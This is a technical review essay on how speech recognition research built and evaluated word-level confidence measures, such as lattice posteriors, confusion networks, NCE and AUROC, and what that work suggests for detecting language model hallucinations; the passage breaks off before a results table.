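# What speech recognition confidence measures teach about detecting language model hallucinations

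## Confidence scores and how they are judged

A confidence measure is a number that estimates how likely a model's output is to be correct. Speech researchers were already working on such measures in the mid-1990s, because speech recognisers make mistakes and their transcripts don't show which words are wrong. Language models now pose the same problem for far more people. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (2023) begins with the factual errors these models make and presents reliable confidence estimates as one way to reduce the harm from them.

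*Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a recogniser's job as mapping a sound wave to the appropriate string of words. A language model takes text, such as a question, and returns more text, picking one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. A listener can usually check a transcript against the recording, for example to hear whether someone said "fifteen" or "fifty". Readers have to check a language model's answer against facts about the world or a document that the user supplied. The word *hallucination* covers fluent output that the input does not support, such as a transcribed sentence that nobody spoke, and fluent output that the facts do not support, such as a wrong date of birth.

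Either way the user receives finished text and has to guess which parts of it are wrong. An overall accuracy figure is little help, because a typist who knows that a recogniser gets 95 words in 100 right still doesn't know which five to fix. In *An Evaluation of Word-Level Confidence Estimation for End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, Oneață, Caranica and colleagues (2021) mention using per-word scores to flag errors for manual correction, avoid mistakes in spoken dialogue systems, and pick out machine-made transcripts that are safe to train on.

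### Two designs of recogniser

*End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) divides the older design into acoustic feature extraction, an acoustic model, a language model and a search. The acoustic model estimates p(X|W), the probability of the audio X if the speaker said the words W. The language model, in this older and narrower sense, estimates p(W), the probability of those words before considering the audio. Bayes' rule combines them to give the probability of the words given the audio, p(W|X) = p(X|W) p(W) / p(X). The search looks for the W with the largest numerator and ignores p(X), which is the same for every candidate, as Aalto University's *Speech Recognition* explains. But a confidence score needs p(X). Without it, the winning score shows only how W compares with other candidates for the same audio, so a poor W can look good if the others are worse.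 The usual solution is to approximate p(X) by summing over the paths in a lattice, a graph of competing word sequences, with their times and scores, that the search produces.

An end-to-end recogniser is a single neural network that turns audio directly into text. In the common encoder-decoder form, an encoder converts the audio into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder writes the transcript one token at a time, with each token depending on the audio and on everything written so far. A language model writes in much the same way, which is a large part of why the two fields are worth comparing. Every token comes with a probability, but getting a good confidence score is not straightforward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition* that a decoder that depends on its full history does not easily yield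 a lattice, a graph of alternative transcripts. The probabilities also tend to be too high. Laptev and Ginsburg (2022), in *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation*, call a model overconfident when the median probability of its wrong predictions is above 0.9, and they describe this as typical of overtrained models of two widely used end-to-end types. Finally, users want scores for words, while the network scores tokens, so developers must choose whether to multiply the token scores, average them or take the lowest.

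### Where a score can come from

Confidence measures divide mainly into posterior-based and learned measures. A posterior-based measure uses probabilities that the model already assigns, or estimates them by sampling from the model, and doesn't require outputs labeled as right or wrong. One example is semantic entropy, the uncertainty over the distinct meanings of a language model's sampled answers. A learned measure comes from a classifier trained on outputs with such labels. For language models, it is also called a trained detector.

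Hui Jiang's 2005 survey of the speech work divides confidence measures more finely, into three families, and Ajorloo's lecture slides, *Speech Recognition Results Confidence Measures*, follow the same division. One family combines predictor features into a single score. The features include the word's duration, its language model score, and the number of the recogniser's top alternatives that contain it. *Neural-Network Based Measures of Confidence for Word Recognition* (Weintraub, Beaufays and colleagues, 1997) used a neural network to combine such features, an early example of a learned measure. Another family uses the posterior p(W|X) itself as the score and focuses on approximating p(X), either from the lattice or from a general-purpose "filler" model of speech.

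The remaining family, utterance verification, runs a statistical test after recognition. Hypothesis H0 is that the audio X came from the recognised word, and H1 is that it came from something else. The test computes the likelihood ratio p(X|H0) / p(X|H1) and accepts the word if the ratio exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, under some conditions, no other test with the same rate of wrongly accepted words rejects fewer correct ones. H1 is the difficult part, because "something else" is not a word and needs a model of its own. If that model is built from speech in general, the method needs no labelled errors and resembles the posterior-based measures, but if it is trained on the recogniser's past mistakes, the method is effectively a learned measure.

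The two-way divide is also blurry because Ajorloo's list of predictor features includes posterior probability. Comparing a posterior-based measure with a learned one therefore often means comparing the posterior alone with a measure that uses the posterior, other evidence and labeled training data. On familiar data, it would be surprising if the learned measure did worse.

### Counting the errors

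Before anyone can grade a confidence score, they need to know which words were wrong. NIST, the US standards institute, distributes a scoring program that aligns the recogniser's output with a reference transcript. The alignment yields substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I), and the word error rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where N is the number of words in the reference. Gillick, Ito and Young (1997), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Confidence Estimation and Evaluation*, warn that this is not one minus the share of recognised words that are correct. Suppose a speaker says 100 words, and the recogniser gets 90 right, garbles five and skips five. The WER is 10%, but 90 of the 95 words on the page are correct, or about 95%. Confidence scores attach to the words on the page.

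The five skipped words never receive a score. Gillick and colleagues set deletions aside, and Laptev and Ginsburg remove them before evaluation. This is reasonable, but a transcript can then have good word-level confidence figures while leaving out half a sentence. A token-by-token score likewise misses an important fact that a language model omits.

### Ranking

Most uses of a confidence score involve accepting words that score above a threshold and checking those below it. A score works well for this if correct words tend to score higher than wrong ones, whatever the actual numbers. Three common metrics measure this property, called ranking.

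AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of correct words accepted against the share of wrong words accepted at every threshold. The area equals the chance that a random correct word scores higher than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the point on the curve where the share of correct words rejected equals the share of wrong words accepted. A lower EER is better, and 50% is guessing.

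The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on which class, correct words or errors, is chosen as the positives. Precision is the share of selected words that are positives, and recall is the share of all positives that are selected. A high AUPR with correct words as positives can hide poor detection of errors. Laptev and Ginsburg scored one recogniser's output on clean audiobook recordings by multiplying its highest token probabilities. The same scores gave an AUPR of 99.36% with correct words as positives and 14.60% with errors as positives. The AUROC was 82.15%.

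### Calibration

A score can rank correct words above incorrect ones and still be inaccurate as a probability. Scores are calibrated when they match how often the words are correct, so about 80% of words scored 0.8 should be right. Gillick and colleagues defined confidence as the probability that a word is correct. They judged a set of scores by whether it predicted which words were correct better than giving every word the same score, equal to the long-run share of correct words.

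Normalised cross-entropy (NCE) uses the same comparison. Take M output words, of which m are correct, so that p = m/M. Write s for a word's score. NIST's *A Tutorial introduction to the ideas behind Normalized cross-entropy* sets out the calculation, which amounts to this:

Hmax = −m log₂ p − (M − m) log₂ (1 − p)

Hconf = −Σ log₂ s (over correct words) − Σ log₂ (1 − s) (over wrong words)

NCE = (Hmax − Hconf) / Hmax

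Hmax is the uncertainty, in bits, about which words are right for someone who knows only p, the overall fraction of words that are right. Hconf is the penalty that the scores incur. NCE is 1 for perfect scores and 0 when every word gets the score p. It has no lower limit.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is simpler. It sorts the words into bins by score and averages the gap in each bin:

ECE = Σ over bins of (words in bin / all words) × |share correct in bin − mean score in bin|

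Zero is best.

If 80 of 100 recognised words are correct, Hmax is 72.2 bits. Suppose one system gives every correct word 0.9 and every wrong word 0.6. Its penalty is 80 × 0.152 for the correct words plus 20 × 1.322 for the wrong ones, or 38.6 bits in all, so NCE = (72.2 − 38.6) / 72.2, or about 0.47. A second system gives the correct words 0.99 and the wrong ones 0.98. The penalty for the correct words is now almost zero, but each wrong word adds 5.64 bits. The total is 114.0 bits and NCE is about −0.58, much worse than no information, even though both systems score every correct word above every wrong one.

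| Scores given (correct / wrong) | AUROC | NCE | ECE, one bin per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 / 0.98 | 1.0 | −0.58 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is the constant score, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. The last column shows that the two calibration metrics can also disagree. ECE grows in proportion to the gap between confidence and accuracy and is almost the same for the first two systems, while NCE uses a logarithmic penalty that is severe for confident mistakes. NIST's scoring software replaces a score of exactly 1.0 with 0.9999999, since the penalty for a wrong word would otherwise be infinite. Even so, one wrong word with that score adds a penalty of about 23 bits, nearly a third of Hmax in this example.

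### What rescaling can and cannot repair

Someone with a few labelled words could rescue the second system easily, by mapping 0.99 to something near 1 and 0.98 to something near 0. NCE would jump to almost 1. AUROC would stay where it was, and this holds for any strictly increasing function f. If word *a* outscores word *b*, then f(*a*) exceeds f(*b*). A threshold t on the old scores accepts exactly the same words as the threshold f(t) on the new ones, so every point on the ROC and precision-recall curves survives, and so does the EER. Rescaling can repair calibration completely and cannot move a single wrong word below a correct one. (A function with flat stretches can do slight harm, by creating ties.)

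Recalibration refits an existing measure's scores using a small labelled sample from the setting where the measure will be used. This may be enough if the measure has lost only its calibration in the new setting. If it no longer reliably ranks correct outputs above incorrect ones, a one-dimensional refit will not help, and the measure needs new evidence.

The guarantee covers only changes to the final score, though. Oneață and colleagues fitted a scale and a shift to their word scores, which left the ranking unchanged. They also fitted a "temperature" that sharpens or flattens each token's distribution before the token scores are combined into word scores. This step can reorder words because it changes some tokens' scores more than others. On recorded TED talks, it raised the AUROC of one entropy-based score from 77.57% to 83.50%. So a method called calibration may also improve ranking, depending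 on where in the calculation it acts.

### The base-rate problem

The base rate is the share of outputs that are wrong in a given dataset. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the wrong words and, by mistake, 10% of the correct ones. Among 1,000 words with 20 errors it flags 16 wrong words and 98 correct ones, a precision of 14%. Among 1,000 words with 300 errors it flags 240 wrong and 70 correct, a precision of 77%. The detector has not changed at all. In general, with base rate π, a share t of errors caught and a share f of correct words flagged,

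precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

A detector that guesses at random has t = f, so the formula reduces to π. The baseline for the area under the precision-recall curve is therefore roughly the base rate, rather than 0 or 0.5, and it varies with the dataset.

Oneață and colleagues ran one recogniser on several datasets. Its WER was 2.7% on clean audiobooks and 28.6% on the volunteer recordings of Common Voice. The area under the precision-recall curve for detecting errors rose from 21.55% on the audiobooks to 48.98% on Common Voice, while the AUROC of the same scores fell from 82.41% to 64.84%. If WER stands in for the base rate of errors (a rough substitute, since it counts deletions), the precision-recall area is about eight times what guessing would give on the audiobooks and less than twice on Common Voice. They conclude that comparing confidence methods across datasets is impossible, which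 seems slightly too strong for AUROC. Each axis of the ROC curve is a proportion within one class, so changing only the mix of right and wrong words doesn't change the AUROC. The 17-point drop therefore reflects a real decline in how well the scores rank right words above wrong ones, although the words and mistakes differ between the two datasets.

Similar areas under the precision-recall curve can also reflect different performance. Li and colleagues scored whole utterances by the recogniser's own probabilities, with correct utterances as positives, and got areas of 33.57% on TED talks and 34.91% on telephone calls. But 72.1% of the TED utterances and 82.7% of the telephone utterances contained an error, so random guessing would have given areas of about 28% and 17%. The equal error rates were 47.66% and 36.59%, so the score was close to chance on the talks and somewhat informative on the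 calls.

Measures based on likelihood have the same weakness. Gillick and colleagues reported the geometric mean of the probabilities that their scores gave to the true outcome, which was whether each word was correct. On newspaper text read aloud, where 87.6% of recognised words were correct, the constant score got 0.688, higher than the 0.587 their best trained model got on telephone conversations. They left comparison across error rates as an open problem. NCE partly solves it by giving the constant score zero at every error rate, but Laptev and Ginsburg note that NCE still favours overconfident methods when the WER is low.

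### Shifts of domain and speaker

Base rates change most when a recogniser is used on speech unlike the data it was built on. Domain shift is a difference in subject, style or recording conditions between the data used to build a measure and the data it is applied to. Speaker shift is a difference in voices, as with new individuals, children or people with other accents. In error rates from around 2023–24 collected by Jurafsky and Martin, good systems got 1.4% of words wrong on clean audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone calls between strangers and 25.5% at dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. The rate was 16.2% for interviews with African American speakers, but interviews differ from audiobooks in style as well as in voice, so this figure cannot separate the effects of domain shift and speaker shift.

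A calibrated confidence measure becomes miscalibrated if recognition accuracy falls and its scores stay the same. Expected calibration error (ECE) is always at least the gap between the average score and the share of correct words. If the scores still average 0.98 when only 75% of the words are right, ECE is at least 0.23, even if every correct word still scores higher than every wrong one.

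## Word probabilities computed from lattices

A recogniser of the older design already produces most of what a posterior-based measure needs. *Confidence Measures for Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition* (2001), by Frank Wessel, Ralf Schlüter and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University, scores each recognised word by its posterior probability given the whole recording, computed from the recogniser's lattice. The group first proposed this in Wessel, Macherey and Schlüter's *Using word probabilities as confidence measures* (1998). The 2001 paper compares several ways of calculating this probability and tests them against rival measures on five corpora.

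### Why the decoding score is not enough

During the search, the recogniser gives each candidate word an acoustic score, the logarithm of a very small probability. A score such as −2,400 means little by itself. Long words score lower than short ones because they cover more frames, the slices of audio (typically one every 10 milliseconds) that the recogniser works on. A bad microphone can also lower the scores of both right and wrong words. Dividing the score by the number of frames corrects for word length but not for the effect of the microphone.

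Kemp and Schaaf's *Estimating Confidence Using Word Lattices* (1997) measured how well various scores correlated with recognition errors in German conversations about scheduling a meeting. In absolute value, the correlation was 0.17 for the acoustic score per frame and 0.52 for a probability computed from the lattice. The lattice probability does better because the total score of all the paths in the lattice estimates the missing denominator, p(X). Dividing a word's score by this total gives the word's share of it, which is comparable across recordings.

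### The forward-backward sum

An edge *e* of the lattice stands for one word with a specific start and end time. Its score s(e) is its acoustic probability multiplied by its language model probability. A path's score is the product of its edges' scores, and Z is the sum of the scores of all complete paths. The posterior probability of an edge is the fraction of Z that comes from paths through that edge.

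Nobody could compute this by listing the paths. Mangu, Brill and Stolcke, in *Finding consensus in speech recognition* (2000), worked with 2,427 utterances from telephone conversations, and the lattices for those utterances contained about 10⁸¹ paths in total. The forward-backward algorithm gets the same answer in two sweeps, one from each end of the utterance:

F(e) = s(e) × Σ F(d), over edges d that end where e begins

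B(e) = s(e) × Σ B(g), over edges g that begin where e ends

p(e|X) = F(e) × B(e) / (s(e) × Z)

For an edge at the start of the lattice, F(e) = s(e), and for an edge at the end, B(e) = s(e). F(e) is the total score of all partial paths from the start up to and including *e*, and B(e) is the total score of all partial paths from *e* to the end. Both include s(e), so the last line divides by it once.

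In a small made-up lattice for a three-word sentence, the first word is "the" or "a". The second is "ship" or "sheep", and the recogniser has kept two versions of "ship" that end 20 milliseconds apart. The last word is "sank", which must start when the previous word ends. The lattice has six paths, and Z is 40.

| Edge | Time (seconds) | s | F | B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.00–0.20 | 3 | 3 | 30 | 0.75 |
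| a | 0.00–0.20 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.25 |
| ship | 0.20–0.50 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 0.30 |
| ship | 0.20–0.52 | 2.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| sheep | 0.20–0.51 | 4.5 | 18 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| sank | 0.50–0.90 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 0.30 |
| sank | 0.52–0.90 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.25 |
| sank | 0.51–0.90 | 1 | 18 | 1 | 0.45 |

The best single path is "the sheep sank", with a score of 13.5, so an ordinary recogniser would print "sheep". (Real scores are far too small for a computer to multiply directly, so programs work with logarithms.)

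### Scaling the acoustic scores

This calculation goes wrong with real scores because a few paths get nearly all the probability, and almost every word on the best path gets a probability close to 1.

The usual explanation is that the acoustic model treats neighbouring frames as independent evidence. A vowel that lasts 100 milliseconds fills ten similar frames, which the model counts as ten separate observations, so small preferences for one word over another multiply into enormous ones. Developers already compensate for this when decoding by multiplying the logarithm of the language model probability by a constant, which was 12 in the recogniser that Mangu and colleagues used. Dividing the acoustic log score by 12 instead would give the same best path, since every path's total log score would be 12 times smaller. However, the sum of the paths' probabilities depends heavily on that overall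 scale.

Suppose two paths get equal language model scores, and their acoustic log scores differ by 24. Without scaling, the odds are e²⁴ to 1, or about 26 billion to 1. Dividing the acoustic log scores by 12 reduces the difference to 2, so the odds are about 7 to 1 and the paths get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

Mangu and colleagues tried different scales on held-out data and got the best results by multiplying the acoustic log scores by 1/12, or about 0.08, and leaving the language model scores unchanged. Wessel and colleagues arrived at 0.05 or 0.06 for the acoustic scores and very nearly 1 for the language model. The two groups used different recognisers but found similar values, which is some evidence that the factor corrects a real defect of the acoustic model.

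Because scaling acts on the paths before they are summed, it can also change which of two words gets the higher probability, much like the temperature that Oneață and colleagues applied before combining token scores. Choosing the scaling factor requires transcribed speech, so the posterior-based measure still has one or two settings to tune, even though it needs no training on right and wrong words.

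### Pooling the shifted copies

Wessel and colleagues first used the probability of a single edge, meaning one word at one exact start and end time. It hardly beat the baseline of treating every word as correct.

The ship example shows why. "Sheep" has the most probable edge in the middle of the sentence, at 0.45, while the two edges for "ship" have 0.30 and 0.25. The "ship" edges differ only in whether the word ended at 0.50 or 0.52 seconds, which doesn't matter for a transcript. Together they have 0.55, so "ship" is the more probable word. All six paths end in "sank", but no edge for it has more than 0.45, because the previous word can end at three different times. A measure based on single edges would mark "sank" as doubtful even though it has no competitors. Real lattices can contain many more such copies of a word. Their number depends on the timing of the neighbouring words and on how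 much the search has discarded, which has little to do with whether the word is right.

The remedy is to add up the probabilities of the copies. The 1998 paper already described summing over hypotheses of the same word at roughly the same time. Adding every overlapping copy can give a total above 1, because a single path may contain the same word twice in a row, as in "very very". It is safer to pick one instant and add the probabilities of the word's edges that cross it. Every path crosses that instant exactly once, so the probabilities of all the edges there sum to 1, and no word's total can exceed 1. At 0.30 seconds, "ship" gets 0.55 and "sheep" gets 0.45. One version of the measure repeats this for each frame that the word covers and keeps the largest total.

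Kemp and Schaaf used the probability of a single link, without pooling, and still reduced the number of wrongly tagged words by 18.3%. The harm from splitting presumably depends on how many shifted copies the recogniser keeps, and their lattices may have had fewer. Pooling removes this dependence on the number of copies.

*Confidence Measures for Statistical Machine Translation* (Ueffing, Macherey and Ney, 2003) extended the method to written output, computing word posteriors for translations from word graphs or lists of the best candidates. Written text has no start and end times, so we need another rule for deciding which words count as the same. A language model can state one fact in many wordings, so the natural choice for its answers is to pool the probabilities of those that share a meaning.

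### Results on five corpora

Wessel and colleagues judged their measures by the confidence error rate. They tagged each recognised word as "correct" or "wrong" by comparing its score with a threshold, then calculated the share of words that were mistagged. The baseline tags every word as "correct", so its confidence error rate is the share of recognised words that are wrong.

This baseline is hard to beat when errors are rare, because tagging a group of words as wrong lowers the confidence error rate only if more than half of them are wrong. The detector in the earlier example flags 80% of wrong words and 10% of correct ones. Among 1,000 words with 300 errors, it misses 60 errors and flags 70 correct words, for a total of 130 bad tags against the baseline's 300. Among 1,000 words with only 20 errors, the same detector at the same threshold makes 102 bad tags, about five times the baseline's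 20.

The five corpora were Dutch enquiries to a train timetable system, German conversations about scheduling appointments, English newspaper text read aloud (counted twice, with vocabularies of 20,000 and 64,000 words), and English broadcast news. On these corpora, the pooled lattice posterior cut the confidence error rate by 19% to 35% relative to the baseline, with the largest gains on spontaneous speech. If 15 of every 100 recognised words are wrong, a cut of that size reduces the number of wrong tags from 15 to about 10 to 12, so most tagging errors remain even with the measure reported to perform best.

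The scores were still useful. According to RWTH Aachen's *Search*, a summary of the group's projects, the researchers used them to adapt a recogniser's acoustic model to new speakers by training it only on high-confidence stretches of audio. Word error rate on spontaneous German speech fell from 22.6% to 21.5%.

Wessel and colleagues chose the scaling factors and the tagging threshold separately for each corpus, using held-out data. This is sound practice because it avoids tuning on the test set, but it also means that every result comes from a measure fitted to the kind of speech on which it was tested. The study shows that the method works for three languages and several speaking styles when it is refitted each time. It doesn't test domain shift. Because the best threshold depends heavily on the base rate, a threshold chosen on the newspaper readings would probably do poorly on the spontaneous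 conversations.

### Lists, stability and density

In the same study, lattice posteriors outperformed the three alternatives tested. Wessel, Macherey and Ney had reached the same conclusion on three corpora in *A comparison of word graph and n-best list based confidence measures* (1999).

An N-best list contains the recogniser's N highest-scoring sentences. To get a word's probability from it, one normalises the sentence scores so that they sum to 1, aligns the sentences, and adds the scores of those that have the word in the position being scored. The calculation is the same as for a lattice but uses far fewer paths, too few for long sentences. If a sentence has ten uncertain positions with two candidate words each, there are 1,024 possible versions of it. A list of 300 holds fewer than a third of them, while a lattice stores them all with twenty edges for the uncertain words.

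Mangu and colleagues measured the difference indirectly, by using word probabilities to choose the transcript with the fewest expected errors. On telephone conversations, where utterances averaged about 8 words, probabilities from a 300-best list lowered the word error rate from 38.5% to 37.9%. Choosing from the same lists with probabilities from the lattice lowered it to 37.6%. On broadcast news, with about 17 words per utterance, the list-based method lowered the rate only from 33.1% to 33.0%, while the full lattice method lowered it to 32.5%.

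Acoustic stability measures confidence without using posterior probabilities. The recogniser produces many transcripts, typically 100, with different weightings of the acoustic and language model scores, and a word's confidence is the share of those transcripts in which it reappears. Hypothesis density, an even cruder measure, counts the lattice edges that span the same stretch of time as the word. When one word is much better than its rivals, the search discards most of them and few edges remain, so many surviving edges suggest that no word was clearly better.

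Kemp and Schaaf compared these on 5,940 words from 20 speakers who were not in the recogniser's training data. Tagging every word as correct was right 85.3% of the time. Acoustic stability raised this to 87.4%, a set of five density features to 87.9% and the single-link probability to 88.0%. The last two differ by about six words, which is negligible. A posterior without pooling therefore seems roughly as good as counting edges, and much of the clear advantage of posteriors in the Aachen papers seems to come from pooling. Kemp and Schaaf got their best results by feeding all such features to a trained classifier, an approach that later work on learned measures developed.

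### When every alternative repeats the mistake

Wessel and colleagues point out a failure of N-best lists that no scaling factor can fix. Sometimes every sentence on the list contains the same wrong word. Because the normalised scores of those sentences add up to 1, the wrong word gets a probability of exactly 1.0.

Such cases arise easily because the top sentences on a list often differ only in one or two small words. A lattice contains far more alternatives, so complete agreement on an error is rarer, but it still happens. In the example above, "sank" has a pooled probability of 1.0, but if the speaker said "shrank" and the search dropped that word early, nothing in the lattice could reveal the mistake.

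Mangu and colleagues found that, after pruning, about a quarter of the transcript positions in their telephone data had only one candidate left, and that candidate was correct 97% of the time. So fewer than one position in a hundred had a wrong word with no competitor, even though the recogniser got more than a third of the words wrong. This suggests that most errors in familiar material leave some sign of uncertainty in the lattice.

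But a competing word is only a partial safeguard, since it can also be wrong. The same researchers found that the most accurate paths through the lattices, chosen with knowledge of the right answer, had a word error rate of 9.5%. So for roughly one word in ten, no path had the right answer, and the posterior calculation divided the probability among wrong words. If one of them was much more plausible than the others, it got a high score. A recogniser with a fixed vocabulary will always divide the probability among wrong words when it encounters a name outside that vocabulary, because no path can contain the name. Lattice posteriors are therefore probably least reliable on new subjects with new terminology, though the five-corpus study was not designed to check this.

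### Confusion networks

Mangu and colleagues extended pooling to reorganise the whole lattice into what they called a confusion network. This is a row of slots, each holding competing words whose probabilities sum to 1.

Their algorithm first removes edges with probabilities below a threshold of 0.001. It then groups edges that have the same word and identical times. Next it merges groups for the same word, starting with those that overlap most in time and have the highest probabilities, which pools the copies shifted in time. Finally it merges groups of different words that could fill the same slot, preferring words that sound alike. Every merge preserves the order of the lattice, so two words that follow each other on any remaining path can't share a slot. Pruning comes first because even a very improbable path with "be" before "me" would otherwise keep those two words out of the same slot.

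If the probabilities in a slot add up to less than 1, the rest belongs to paths that have no word there, and the algorithm assigns it to an empty word. This is useful because skipped words otherwise get no score. For example, if the empty word is the most likely choice in a slot, with probability 0.6, the estimated chance that the output is missing a word there is 0.4.

Taking the most probable entry in each slot gives what Mangu and colleagues call the consensus hypothesis. In their example, a speaker said "I'm doing fine". The recogniser's most probable sentence was "I do inside", which has all three words wrong and had a probability of 0.16. The consensus hypothesis was "By doing fine", which has one word wrong. Its probability as a sentence was only 0.11, but its words had probabilities of 0.45, 0.49 and 0.28 because other sentences on the list shared them. These add up to an expected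 1.22 correct words, against 0.79 for "I do inside".

Over the whole test set, the consensus hypothesis lowered the word error rate from 38.5% to 37.3%, while the share of sentences with at least one error rose slightly, from 65.3% to 65.8%. This is expected, because choosing the best single path minimises sentence errors. The broadcast news experiments kept the pruning threshold from the telephone data and again set the acoustic scale to the inverse of the new system's language model weight (13). The word error rate fell by 1.1 points on clean read speech and 0.5 points for non-native speakers, but did not fall on telephone speech. Of the results in these studies, this comes closest to testing whether the settings transfer, and it is encouraging. However, it only covers the choice of words, and a probability can be good enough to pick the best of several candidates but still be far off as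 an estimate of how often that candidate is right.

Gunnar Evermann and Phil Woodland compared pooling by time with pooling by confusion network in *Large Vocabulary Decoding and Confidence Estimation Using Word Posterior Probabilities* (2000). Mangu and colleagues describe the results as close, with one or the other slightly better depending on the acoustic models and the size of the lattices.

### Inflated probabilities and how to correct them

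Both kinds of posterior tend to be too high because their denominator, Z, is too small. Z should cover every possible sentence, but a lattice contains only those that survived the search.

The probabilities of the ten sentences in the "doing fine" example add up to 0.79. If the recogniser had kept only these ten and renormalised, the probability of "doing" would have risen from 0.49 to 0.62 and that of the incorrect "by" from 0.45 to 0.57, with no new evidence for either. Heavier pruning inflates the probabilities more.

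Evermann and Woodland corrected this with a mapping learned from transcribed speech. A decision tree divides the range of posteriors into intervals, and within each interval a straight line converts the posterior into a confidence score that matches how often such words were correct. If words with a posterior near 0.9 are correct 80% of the time, the mapping sends 0.9 to 0.8. This early form of recalibration requires only enough labelled words to fit a few line segments.

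The mapping does not change how words are ranked as long as all its segments slope upwards. It applies the same correction to every utterance, although pruning removes more of the probability from some utterances than from others. A developer who changes the pruning, or uses the recogniser on speech where the search loses more of the good candidates, would have reason to refit the mapping. The mapping also cannot separate words that share a score. If it were fitted to the positions with a single candidate in the telephone data, it would give all of them about 0.97, including the 3% that are wrong.

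## Classifiers trained on recogniser errors, and new speakers

Recalibration gives a mumbled "a" and a clearly spoken "Wednesday" the same confidence if they have the same posterior. A learned measure can separate them because it also uses other facts about each word.

Three groups published confidence measures trained on recogniser errors in 1997, a year before the Aachen group first proposed its lattice-based word probabilities. All three already used a posterior, or something close to one, as an input. Since then, the main changes have been in how many other inputs developers add and how many labelled errors they have to train on.

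### Three classifiers from 1997

Weintraub and colleagues trained their neural network on about 20,500 recognised words from telephone conversations and tested it on about 2,400 others. Of its 13 inputs, five measured how well the audio fitted the word, four came from the language model, three were posteriors computed from an N-best list, and one was the number of speech sounds in the word, on the intuition that short words are wrong more often. The recogniser got 48.89% of the words wrong, so tagging every word as correct gave a tagging error of 48.89%. Using the best single input, an N-best posterior, reduced the error to 31.38%, and using the full network reduced it to 27.70%.

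They then retrained the network with one input missing at a time. Without its best posterior, the network mistagged 29.55% of words, while no other omission raised the figure above 28.16%. The posterior was therefore clearly the most valuable input, but the other twelve together did better than the posterior alone. Two of those twelve were partial posteriors, computed from only the acoustic scores or only the language model scores.

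Gillick and colleagues used logistic regression, which sets log(p / (1 − p)) equal to a weighted sum of the predictors plus a constant, where p is the probability that the word is correct. The share of the 100 best sentences that had the word in the same position was the most informative of the five predictors on three of their four corpora. Its weight was positive on all four, but the weight for word duration was positive for English telephone calls and newspaper readings, close to zero for Spanish calls and negative for Mandarin calls. The researchers found the Mandarin result puzzling, since longer words are normally easier to recognise. A model fitted to the newspaper readings would have raised the scores of long Mandarin words when it should have lowered them.

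Kemp and Schaaf got 88.0% of tags right with the lattice probability alone and 90.0% with all 18 of their features, a difference of about 120 words in a test set of 5,940. Their speaker counts imply that nobody appeared in both the training and the test set, so the extra features also helped with new speakers, although everyone was talking about scheduling a meeting.

### Why extra evidence should help

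The general argument for learned measures needs only a little information theory. Let C stand for whether a word is correct, Q for its posterior and X for any other features. The lowest average logarithmic penalty that any score based on Q alone can achieve is the conditional entropy H(C|Q). With the other features it is H(C|Q, X), and

H(C|Q) − H(C|Q, X) = I(C; X|Q) ≥ 0

The right-hand side is the information that X adds about correctness once Q is known, and it can't be negative. NCE uses the same penalty, so the best classifier that has the posterior among its inputs has an NCE at least as high as that of the posterior alone, however carefully the posterior is recalibrated.

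The classifier works well only if it can learn the right function from a limited number of labelled words, and if the words it scores resemble those it trained on. Suppose 1,000 words have a posterior of 0.9, half of them short and half long, and that in the training data 80% of the short ones and 96% of the long ones are correct. Recalibrating the posterior gives every word a score of 0.88. A classifier that also uses word length gives the short words 0.80 and the long words 0.96, which is more accurate for each group. But if a new speaker slurs long words, so that 96% of the short ones and 80% of the long ones are correct, the score of 0.88 is still right on average, while the classifier wrongly ranks the long words above the short ones.

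A learned measure can improve on the posterior only to the extent that the recogniser's probabilities are wrong. All its features come from the audio and the recogniser's own workings. If the recogniser's models were exactly right, p(W|X) would be the true probability given the audio, and nothing else computed from that audio could improve on it.

This makes it less surprising that Wessel and colleagues found no benefit from combining measures. Hypothesis density and acoustic stability are indirect signs of competition between words, while a pooled lattice posterior measures that competition directly. Kemp and Schaaf's posterior was unpooled, so these features had more to add. Adding density and stability to their lattice probability gave 0.9 points of the 2-point gain, and adding 11 features from outside the lattice, such as word length and speaking rate, gave the rest. So both the quality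 of the posterior and the variety of the features seem to matter. The type of classifier made little difference. With the same full set of features, a linear classifier scored 90.0%, a decision tree 89.6% and a neural network 90.1%.

### Twenty features and a recurrent network

A later study gives a harder test, because it includes the Aachen group's pooled posteriors both as the baseline and among the classifier's inputs. Del-Agua, Giménez and colleagues (2018), in *Speaker-Adapted Confidence Measures for ASR using Deep Bidirectional Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe each recognised word by 20 features. Eight come from decoding:

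- the word's overall score, its acoustic score, and its acoustic score per frame
- its duration
- its language model probability, and the length of the word sequence on which the language model based it
- the average number of competing words over the same stretch of audio
- whether the word appears in both of the recogniser's two best transcripts

The other twelve come from the lattice. Three are the forward, backward and edge probabilities of the forward-backward algorithm. The remaining nine are word posteriors computed from acoustic scores, language model scores or both, then summed, averaged or maximised over the frames of the word.

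The classifier also receives the word itself as an embedding, a list of 10 to 80 numbers. The network learns a separate embedding for each common word and one shared embedding for all rare words. This way it can learn that certain words are often wrong, and words that behave alike can end up with similar numbers. A bidirectional recurrent network reads the transcript forwards and backwards, so each word's score can depend on everything before and after it. Del-Agua and colleagues trained two versions, one with memory cells that hold information over longer stretches, and averaged their outputs.

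They tested the system on English audiobooks from the LibriSpeech corpus and on Spanish university lectures from poliMedia. The comparison included a conditional random field, an older type of classifier that accounts for dependencies between consecutive words. The last column gives the share of words mistagged, which is the Aachen group's confidence error rate.

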